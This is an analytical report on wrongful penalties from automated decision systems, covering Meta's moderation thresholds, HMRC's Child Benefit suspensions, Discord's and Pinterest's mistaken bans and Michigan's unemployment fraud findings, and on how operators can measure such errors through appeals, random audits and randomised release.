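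The Oversight Board suggested that the lower threshold may have made this mistake more likely. It may equally have made no difference, since a post with a high score could well have been removed under the old threshold too. The appeal was the clearer failure, because the Board found that no person was involved in either the removal or the appeal decision. If a classifier wrongly gives a video a high score, running a classifier again is unlikely to correct the error.

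The second removal, in the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, has not been shown to depend on the lower threshold. A Facebook user posted footage of a woman begging her Hamas kidnappers not to kill her. Meta had banned all footage of the moment of attack on visible victims, at first fearing that people would share it to celebrate the attack. It had added this video to a bank of known material so that its software would remove copies, and it withheld strikes for these automatic matches. Within weeks, the hostages' families were sharing the footage to raise awareness, and others were using it to answer claims that the attack hadn't happened. This was a pure concept shift, because the video was identical and only the reason for posting it had changed.

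Meta recognised the change but was slow to act on it. On about 20 October it began allowing such footage with a warning screen, but only from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review, because it was unsure how much review capacity it had. It extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, but only for new posts. The Board found the original ban reasonable in the first days but held that Meta should have relaxed it sooner.

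Meta described the lowered thresholds as temporary, but by 11 December, 65 days after the attack, it had still not returned them to their earlier levels. Two later updates on its human-rights commitments in the region give no date for doing so. Meta (2024) reports extra moderation resources for Hebrew, and Meta (2025) describes a system, launched in November 2024, that sends Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to help with future surges.

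Nobody outside Meta knows how many posts it wrongly removed because of the lower thresholds. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship of posts about Palestine, but cautioned that they weren't necessarily representative. The cases came from more than 60 countries, while the lower thresholds applied only to content from Israel and Gaza, so other causes must explain many of them.

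### Meta raises its thresholds in January 2025

Fifteen months after the attack, Meta moved in the opposite direction, this time as general policy. It required more confidence before removing content, switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, and sometimes required several layers of review. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report a post before it acted.

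Meta justified the change with an estimate of its own errors. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of these removals were mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. At two million removals a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily, most of them not caused by emergency measures.

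Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. But a platform that removes half as many posts makes half as many mistakes even if its judgement is no better. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. Precision is the better measure, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram worldwide by mid-2026, slightly above the 80–90% range that the December 2024 estimate implies. If the two estimates are comparable, precision has improved, but much of the fall in mistakes probably came from removing less.

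The effect on harmful content is harder to establish. Meta tracks it through prevalence, an estimate of the share of content views that break its rules. In the first quarter after the change, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and Meta attributed part of the rise to its work on reducing mistakes. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

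By the second quarter of 2026 the figure for violent and graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21%, about three times its level before the change. The higher thresholds don't account for all of that increase. Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* explains that changes in how reviewers label samples had pushed up several of the measurements. But detection settings clearly matter, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* reports that adjusting its detection technology brought the figure down from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025.

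An outside study reached a much more alarming conclusion. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, used language models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, from the six months before the change and the six months after it. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts. The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the shares in this table, calculated from those totals, are more informative:

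| | Comments before | Comments after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | about 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

Threats quadrupled in number but rose by about two-thirds as a share of comments, and harassment did not rise as a share. A representative who receives four times as many threats is worse off whatever the share, but Meta had also begun recommending political content more widely, which probably explains much of the increase. The models' accuracy of about 79% adds uncertainty. Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be right, since an average over everything people see on Facebook can stay flat while politicians' pages get worse.

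According to the same article, Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. If 10 to 20 percent of the earlier removals were mistakes, eliminating all of them would account for at most 7 million of the 17.8 million drop. Unless people posted far less harmful material, most of the remaining drop must have come from real violations that Meta now left up or posts that its new, looser rules allowed.

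### Whether an emergency justifies over-enforcement

A missed violation can do much more harm in a crisis, which is a good argument for lowering the threshold. In the first week after 7 October, Hamas was circulating videos of hostages and people feared that it would broadcast executions. A platform that waited for a reviewer to check every copy would have helped to spread the videos. The Oversight Board accepts that a crisis can justify exceptional, temporary limits on expression.

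A crisis can also make wrongful penalties more harmful. Removing footage of a bombed hospital does more harm when journalists can't get in, as does stopping a benefit payment when the recipient has just lost a job. The Board therefore rejected safety as a reason for erring towards the removal of graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. It regarded withholding strikes as helpful but insufficient, because the public still loses the information. It also noted that Meta faced a different problem in Gaza in November than during the October attack, when terrorists were broadcasting their own atrocities on social media. Meta still had the lower threshold in place in November, although part of the original justification for it no longer applied.

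YouTube's decision looks the most defensible of the three. Most people whose videos it wrongly removed lost only the video, not their channel, and YouTube had prepared for the extra appeals. One could still object that YouTube never showed how many harmful videos the broader enforcement caught, so the benefit is as uncertain as the harm.

Bank of America faced a wave of fraud and couldn't pay every complaint. But being unable to investigate complaints justified, at most, delaying refunds. It didn't justify cutting customers off from the rest of their benefits. After the change in March 2021, the filter kept running, but customers could lift the block by proving who they were. The bank could have started with that milder penalty in September. It had less reason than a neutral party to look for a milder option, because false complaints threatened its own money while the freezes affected its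 customers.

The emergency argument also depends on the reviewers coming back. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June 2026, with no crisis to explain it. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the new systems often remove posts they shouldn't, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Those figures are averages, so results could still be worse in some languages. If they hold up, Meta has a case for using the software even when it isn't short of staff. It would still need people to hear the appeals,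 as the Al-Shifa video showed.

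## Safeguards removed or bypassed in full operation

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to about 23,800 families because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of them were still entitled to the money. HMRC had tried the scheme a year earlier and judged it a success, but that trial included a safeguard that HMRC later removed. HMRC was short of experienced staff, but it faced no emergency like those that led YouTube and Meta to loosen their enforcement. It removed the safeguard without weighing the effect on eligible families.

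### The Child Benefit pilot and rollout

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and is worth £27.05 a week for a first child in 2026–27. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but HMRC relies on them to report the move and may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find parents who hadn't reported a move. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger records and returned the details of anyone who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. The length of the apparent absence served as the score, and 12 weeks as the threshold.

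Passenger records are weak evidence that somebody has emigrated. Airlines send them before departure, so they include people who booked a flight and never took it. The Home Office search also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could be used to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived.

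The pilot, from March to December 2024, took a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff checked each match against the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, and dropped anyone who evidently still had a job in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to everyone else before writing to ask for proof of residence, so the harshest feature of the scheme was there from the start. HMRC thought the pilot justified suspending payments first, because 61% of the suspended families turned out to be ineligible.

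| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched for absences | 12 months | five years |
| Employment check | before suspension | weeks after suspension |
| Payment stopped before any reply | yes | yes |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by employment check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Families suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible by April 2026 | 2,245 | 9,010 |
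| Ineligible, as a share of matches | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible, as a share of suspensions | 61% | 38% |

HMRC had planned to run the rollout with staff from its tax credits work, who knew how to investigate claims, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The employment check takes judgement, since a payment in the records may be a pension or come from an overseas employer, and HMRC thought it too complicated for newcomers. It moved the check to the end of the process, after the family had already lost its payments. *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, from The Detail, the Belfast news site that first exposed the problem, reports HMRC's explanation that it had removed the check by mistake. According to the National Audit Office, though, staff chose to make the change at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official was responsible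 for approving such changes.

A cross-government board gave the wider rollout final approval in July, based on the pilot. HMRC hadn't told the board about the workshop's decisions. This broke no rule, because the board's remit covered the sharing of data and not what HMRC did with it afterwards. But the pilot had tested a process that HMRC had abandoned by then.

The search covered five years of travel instead of one, though nobody had decided to make that change. HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot. The wider search caught new kinds of innocent claimant. For example, a family might have lived abroad in 2021, come home, had a baby and properly claimed Child Benefit, and the old absence would now count against them.

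HMRC says that it used no automated decision-making and that a member of staff made each suspension. But the remaining checks, for things like deaths and existing enquiries, removed only 5% of the original matches. All 23,794 enquiries began with a suspension, so in practice the match determined whose payments stopped.

### How much of the damage came from the missing check

HMRC caused this distribution shift by changing whom it suspended; families hadn't changed how they travelled. The pilot had measured 61% precision for suspending people with a recent apparent absence and no evident UK job. HMRC then suspended people with an apparent absence at some point in five years, whether or not they had a job, so the pilot's figure didn't estimate the precision for this group.

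HMRC could have predicted part of the drop from the pilot's figures. If it had skipped the employment check in 2024, it would have suspended all 4,183 matched families, and 54% of them would have been ineligible. Removing the check therefore accounts for a fall from 61% to 54%, but not for the further fall to 38%, because the 54% already includes the families that the check had cleared.

HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, once problems emerged, to let families confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to establish. If this concession explains the whole difference, and 54% of the matches were really ineligible, roughly 3,500 families kept a benefit they weren't entitled to. The five-year search is another plausible cause. People who went away years ago and came back are likely to have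 UK jobs, which would fit the rise from 13% to 22% in the share of matches that the employment check cleared. But HMRC also used a simpler version of that check in the rollout, giving claimants the benefit of the doubt, and this could have raised the share too. The figures can't separate these explanations.

Some people were wrongly labelled "ineligible", because HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* describes a single mother with no passport who thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until her money failed to arrive. She got her payments back, but others like her may not have called. The rollout also made replying harder. The pilot's form had 14 questions, but most families in the rollout probably received a new 14-page form with 73 questions, which HMRC hadn't tested and which was meant for people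 who had travelled to European countries.

*Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, directly attributes many wrongful suspensions to the missing check. When HMRC finally ran the check, it cleared 5,327 families. The effect of the longer search on the overall error rate is an inference.

Keeping the check would still have left many innocent families without their money. In the pilot, it cleared only 527 of the 1,938 eligible families because it doesn't detect people who are self-employed or living on benefits. Applied to 23,794 matches, the pilot's process would have wrongly suspended payments to about 8,000 families. HMRC had judged the pilot mainly by the money it saved, with an estimated return of £14 for every £1 spent, when the government normally asks for £3. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for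 thousands* reports that officials rated the likely harm as "minimal" and expected appeals to correct errors.

### Why Northern Ireland was hit hardest

Many families in Northern Ireland fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, then drive north across a land border with no passport checks. The Home Office records their departure but not their return. An outbound flight with no recorded return is therefore weaker evidence of emigration for a family in Belfast than for one in Manchester. In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive reports that 744 of the 826 families HMRC investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible (Marks, 2026). That is 90%, compared with about 61% for the whole rollout.

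The pilot included enough cases from Northern Ireland to reveal the problem if HMRC had broken its results down by region. Another senior HMRC official suggested at a parliamentary hearing that the pilot had been too small. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports his estimate that it had looked at only about 140 cases there. The pilot figures that The Detail obtained show 129 flagged families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left. The other 101 were flagged wrongly, compared with the 59 or so expected if the error rate had been the same as in the rest of the pilot. A gap that large almost never arises by chance.

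Northern Ireland had the worst error rate, apparently because of the route claimants travelled rather than anything else about them. When HMRC relaunched the scheme, it excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and found that those who had gone elsewhere were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK. Even so, about 95% of the wrongly suspended families lived in Great Britain.

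### Why the official figures kept changing

HMRC's figure for the share of suspended families who were eligible rose from 15% to 63% and then 71%, before falling to 58%.

| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Still open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | 2,500 (11%) | 20,800 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) | 12,000 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 (54%) | 10,000 |
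| End of February 2026 | 13,700 (58%) | 13,700 (58%) | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 14,400 (61%) | 100 |

Eligible families' cases closed first. A parent who has lost an income and can prove where she lives gets in touch quickly, while someone who has emigrated may never answer, and HMRC has to wait before closing the case. The 15% was therefore only the share of families HMRC had cleared so far, and was almost no guide to the other 85%. Using the share of closed cases instead would have been just as misleading in the opposite direction. On the corrected figures, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, and two months later the share was 41%.

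HMRC had also overcounted eligible families by including cases that it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter that Marks sent in March. The error added more than 4,000 families to the count in both November and December, so the 71% figure was never correct.

The 58% figure is now out of date too, because families have continued to appeal successfully. By 27 July the number of ineligible families had fallen from 9,600 to 9,300, or 39% of closed cases. Marks expects the remaining appeals to lower that share by at most about one more percentage point. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a much lower count of eligible claimants who lost payments without warning, "over 8000", apparently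 because it leaves out those whom the employment check cleared later.

### How HMRC found out, and what it changed

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August, then several thousand a week from late September. Phone calls gave the earliest warning. Calls equalled 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September and 13% two weeks later. HMRC had expected more calls as it scaled up, and it had no target or measure for how claimants were faring. It tracked complaints only for Child Benefit as a whole, where a few thousand angry families made no visible difference. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, but the following week it opened 5,240 enquiries, its highest weekly total. About 60% of all suspensions came after the week in which calls reached 13%.

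HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October. Over the next few weeks it ran the employment check on the families whose payments it had already suspended, apologised, and gave people four more weeks to reply. Families who proved eligible got their missed payments in full. By April 2026 HMRC had also paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had assumed for the year, partly because it completed far fewer enquiries than planned. It now expects to save less than the £366 million it had forecast over five years. The £60 million is still substantial, and the families who had moved abroad would probably have kept drawing the benefit for years.

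HMRC could have warned families before suspending their payments and still made nearly all of the savings. Under the relaunched scheme, which began in March 2026, families have a month to reply before HMRC stops any payment, and another month before it ends their claim. At current rates, one extra month of benefit for 9,300 ineligible families with one or two children each would cost between about £1.1 million and £1.8 million, or at most 3% of the savings. HMRC could recover some of that money. Eligible families who answered the first letter promptly would lose no payments.

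In the relaunch, HMRC also moved the employment check back to the start of the process, added sea and rail journeys to the data, excluded children born after the absence, and cut the number of documents required from families from four to two. It capped new cases at 50 a week at first and had a separate team check every one. It raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so the weekly number must later have risen well above 100.

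Marks reports that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by then were ineligible, and compares this favourably with 39% in the first rollout. The true improvement may be larger, because eligible families' cases closed first in that rollout, but 650 cases out of 4,100 are too few to be sure. To recover some of the lost savings, HMRC is again considering a longer search period, this time excluding absences that ended before the family's claim began. It would do well to run another pilot too, because the 2024 pilot can't show how precise a longer search will be.

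### Discord's image bans, May to July 2026

A safeguard can also fail because the software doesn't carry it out. Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, checks uploaded images for copies and near-copies of known harmful material. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it planned to handle false positives. When an image matched, the system was supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee reviewed the image, then lift the pause if it was harmless.

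From May 2026 a bug made the system ban the account instead. It also stopped bans from lifting automatically, so users stayed banned even after a reviewer had cleared them. The images included chessboards, spreadsheets and inventory grids from the game Minecraft, according to the AI Incident Database's *Discord users*. Discord counted about 8,200 bans up to early July and another 200 over the following weekend. It says it has restored every account, but users disputed this in a note attached to its post on X.

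This was a software fault, not a distribution shift. Nothing suggests that people had begun to post more grids or that Discord had moved its threshold, and the company's own account attributes the bans to the bug. The reason grids matched at all is a matter of inference. Similarity tools often reduce an image to a coarse pattern of light and dark, and a chessboard may well share its pattern with a banned image laid out as a grid.

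Under the intended penalty, users affected by the same false positives would have had only a short wait. Discord's reviewers were apparently making correct decisions throughout, but the decisions had no effect, and the company admits that it should have caught this sooner. There were between 100 and 200 bans a day, few enough to miss. Comparing bans with reviewers' verdicts would have exposed the fault almost at once, because thousands of banned accounts had no confirmed violation.

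### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided cases, including some dating back to 2007, without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. Claimants it found guilty had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times the amount.

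The state later reviewed 22,427 of the computer's fraud findings, and 93% of them were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. That figure covers only the computer's findings, though people often apply it to everything MiDAS did. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the full review, which the state finished in August 2017 and which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

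"Wrong" here means that the person hadn't committed fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't been dishonest. The system could detect overpayments, but it was issuing findings about intent, which it had little evidence of. It also misread wages, because employers report pay by the quarter and the agency spread each total evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the seven weeks when they were claiming unemployment benefit.

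Staff didn't reliably catch this. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the cases that staff had handled, attributes 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. A reviewer who works from the same averaged figures as the computer will tend to make the same mistake. Although 44% is far better than 85%, review may not explain the whole difference, since the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest.

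The agency chose to omit human review and to average wages, and both practices are documented. The state's findings don't point to a change in claimants' behaviour. The number of wrongful findings that a proper review would have prevented can only be inferred. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and reports a further $20 million settlement, for which claimants had waited nearly nine years.

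## How wrongful penalties are counted, and why the count comes late

Michigan learned how often its fraud findings were wrong only by reviewing 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. An operator that waits for its errors to emerge will find fewer of them, and find them later, than one that reviews its past cases. A penalty often prevents the event that would have shown whether it was right, and the people who complain aren't typical of everyone penalised.

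### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank that blocks a payment never learns whether the cardholder would have disputed it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge releases him. In both settings, the decision determines which cases have a known outcome, so a bank can count the frauds it let through but not the honest payments it stopped. The payment processor Stripe warns merchants in its documentation that they can't know which blocked payments would have turned out fraudulent.

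Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections like this often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. One reason is that reweighting needs some labelled cases of each kind, and a strict threshold leaves no labelled cases above it.

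Missing labels also make the next model worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about his work at Stripe, Manapat describes a fraud model that blocked payments scoring above 50 out of 100. A year later Stripe trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and it was much worse. Manapat doesn't think fraudsters' adaptation explains such a large drop. The first model had blocked much of the fraud, so the second had fewer examples of fraud to learn from. According to the abstract for another Stripe talk, at a PyData conference, models trained only on payments that went through would "forget" how to detect the fraud their predecessors blocked.

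Fraud labels for payments that go through arrive late. A cardholder can take two months to notice a theft and dispute it, so the most recent data would count many stolen payments as legitimate. Stripe therefore leaves the latest 60 days of payments out of training and testing, which means the newest payments in the test are already two months old when the model goes live. Similarly, HMRC's Child Benefit figures kept changing because eligible families' cases closed first.

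### What appeals miss

Appeals are the easiest evidence of mistakes to collect. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. A fifth of the wrongly suspended users and 2% of the others appeal, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The platform receives 380 appeals and reverses 200 suspensions. The reversals amount to 2% of all suspensions and 53% of appeals, but the true error rate is 10%.

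The 2% figure is too low because 800 wrongly suspended people never appealed. Some may not have understood the notice, and others may have opened a new account. If reviewers also reject some valid appeals, the figure falls further. It could overstate the error rate only if reviewers reinstated many accounts that had broken the rules.

The 53% reversal rate depends mostly on who appeals. If the platform adds a simple appeal button and 10% of the rule-breakers start using it, appeals rise to 1,100 and the reversal rate drops to 18%, though the platform makes as many mistakes as before. By the same two measures, YouTube reversed 1.4% of all its removals from spring 2020 and 50% of those that were appealed.

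Both measures fell at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, during a period when it has admitted penalising people wrongly. In the spring of 2025, users complained for weeks that they had lost their accounts without any apparent reason. Perez (2025), in *Pinterest finally admits mass bans were a mistake*, reports that Pinterest at first said only that it had heard their concerns, and asked anyone banned in error to message it. On 13 May it admitted that "an internal error led to over-enforcement and some accounts were mistakenly deactivated". It said it had reinstated many of them, but gave no number and didn't explain the error. According to Social Media Today, Pinterest denied that relying too heavily on AI had caused it.

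Pinterest's *Transparency report* for the first half of 2025 places the over-enforcement under its child safety policy. These are the figures for accounts under that policy, with the last two quarters taken from Pinterest's following report and the percentages calculated from the counts:

| Quarter | Accounts deactivated | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of deactivations |
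|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 78,233 | 8,197 | 5,377 | 66% | 6.9% |
| Q4 2024 | 134,105 | 15,623 | 7,249 | 46% | 5.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 340,942 | 39,979 | 12,157 | 30% | 3.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 615,313 | 91,348 | 6,883 | 8% | 1.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 127,577 | 21,534 | 6,665 | 31% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 50,042 | 8,768 | 2,684 | 31% | 5.4% |

Pinterest apologised in the second quarter of 2025, although that was its most accurate quarter as judged by appeals. It may have reinstated accounts in bulk without counting them as successful appeals, or its reviewers may have upheld wrongful bans. Most of the extra bans may also have been correct, since Pinterest attributes the increase only "in part" to the error. The published figures can't be used to tell which of these explanations are correct. Reversals also aren't an exact count of mistakes, because Pinterest sometimes grants an appeal to give a user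 another chance.

The number of deactivated accounts was a better warning, since it more than quadrupled in six months. Pinterest also reports suspected child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes such reports to the police. The number of Pins (saved images) it reported rose from 3,111 in the last quarter of 2024 to 202,866 in the second quarter of 2025, and Pinterest attributes part of that increase to the same internal error. Pinterest doesn't say how many of the reports were mistaken.

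### Auditing a random sample of penalties

An operator can get a much better estimate by picking penalties at random, whether or not anyone has appealed, and having reviewers decide each case afresh. If they find 20 wrongful penalties in a sample of 400, the estimated error rate is 5%. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

or about two percentage points either way. An operator that had imposed 100,000 penalties could then say that between about 3,000 and 7,000 of them were probably wrongful. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of penalties, so a huge platform can manage with the same 400 cases as a small one. Halving the margin would take 1,600 cases.

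This margin accounts only for sampling error. Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when wrongful penalties are rare. Suppose 1% of penalties are wrongful and reviewers recognise all of those, but also mislabel 2% of the correct penalties as wrongful. The audit would put the error rate at about 3%, three times the true rate. Reviewers who rely on the same faulty assumption as the system miss wrongful penalties, so the audit puts the error rate too low. This may have happened in Michigan if investigators used the same averaged wages as the computer.

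Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes an audit of this kind. Staff label samples of the content that Meta has acted against, and Meta publishes the result as a 95% range. Sometimes two people label each item and a third settles disagreements. Meta's mid-2026 precision figures for Facebook and Instagram use this method, so they are better evidence than any count of appeals. But they are averages over content, and they could stay the same even if a rare, severe penalty were often applied by mistake. If a rule accounts for 1% of penalties, a sample of 400 will include only about four of its cases. The operator needs a separate sample for each penalty that can do serious harm.

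Audits work best when the record contains the evidence. A reviewer can read a post that the software removed, but often can't tell whether a blocked payment was made with a stolen card.

### Letting a random share of cases through

A payments operator can estimate how many of its blocks are wrongful by letting a random sample of those payments through. Suppose its system would block 20,000 payments in a month. It releases 1,000 of them at random, and 400 turn out to be legitimate. Each released payment represents 20, so the operator estimates that 8,000 of the 20,000 blocks would have been wrongful, with a margin of about 600 either way. But it has to wait for cardholders to dispute the fraudulent payments before it counts. If they have reported only half of the 600 frauds by then, 700 payments will look legitimate and the estimate will be 14,000.

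Manapat describes Stripe using this method. The simplest version lets through 5% of the payments Stripe would otherwise block. A refined version releases more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Stripe then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. It can use the same data to estimate the effect of raising the threshold. It can also train the next model on the weighted payments, which include examples of the fraud that the previous model was blocking.

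The refined version costs less, but it gives a poor estimate of errors at the highest scores. If the operator releases only one in a thousand of the highest-scoring payments, each legitimate one it finds adds 1,000 to the estimate, and finding none is weak evidence that none were blocked. This matters if a software fault starts giving legitimate payments very high scores.

Releasing payments also lets through fraud that the operator could have stopped. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for these losses. He explains that the merchant usually bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment, so a processor that runs this experiment ought to reimburse its merchants.

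A randomised release would be unethical where it risks harm that money can't repair. In the case behind the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), an Instagram user posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta failed to review either one promptly. The journalist told the Board that the user's posts had led to a barrage of threats and that she'd had to take security measures. No platform should leave up a random 5% of such posts, or of child abuse images, to improve its statistics. Reviewers can instead audit removed images without putting them back online.

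### The account bans at Meta

In 2025 many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes people who lost personal and business data and feared a police visit. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, which summarises BBC reporting, says more than 36,000 people had signed a petition. In June 2025 Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. Another OECD entry attributes the June episode to a malfunction that suspended groups around the world, including some that had broken no rules.

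Meta also overturned some individual bans after journalists asked about them. Slashdot, again summarising the BBC, describes a man who spent a month appealing an Instagram ban. A human moderator apparently checked his case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored his account, apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. It then banned him again, hours after the BBC contacted Meta about him. Anyone counting wrongful penalties by appeal outcomes would have classed his original ban as correct after the June review.

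Meta could have wrongly banned thousands of people, as users claim, even if errors were a small share of its bans, as Meta says. The Annapurna Express reports that Meta removed 635,000 accounts in July over sexualised content involving children. If 99% of those removals were correct, Meta still wrongly accused the owners of 6,350 accounts of a serious crime. Petition signatures can't establish the number of wrongful bans, because nobody checks whether signatories were wrongly banned, and many people who were will never have heard of the petition.

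Meta has since admitted another error, a bug in the last quarter of 2025 that raised the number of false positives by over 100% for "a very brief period". It did not say how long that period was or how many people the bug affected.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the journalist's case, its first about an account ban. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had posted nothing of the kind. Some said they had no way to appeal, or that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls many of these experiences anecdotal, and it has no power to hear appeals against bans. But Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that users with disabled accounts are "often unable to appeal". If he is right, the number of reversals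 will understate Meta's mistakes even more than usual.

The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) recounts several cases from a *New York Times* investigation, which was published on 21 July 2026, according to Notebookcheck. Camille Hanson and her husband had nearly a million followers for their English-teaching business when Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She recovered them only when the *Times* intervened. If the hackers posted such material, an auditor who looked only at the posts would record her ban as correct, so an audit of bans also has to check who controlled the account.

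The Next Web also reports Meta's reply, in which the company said its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Meta later gave the *Guardian* the same figures. It added in the reply that older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* raised. That is a fair defence of the new tools, but the older ones were Meta's too. The 13% figure also compares the new tools with human reviewers, while the users were complaining about bans by software.

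The claimed improvement is modest even if it is accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 removals, 900 correct and 100 wrongful. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the new tools would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrongful ones on the same material, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. It is unclear from the claim as reported whether missed violations count as mistakes, or whether the test included account bans.

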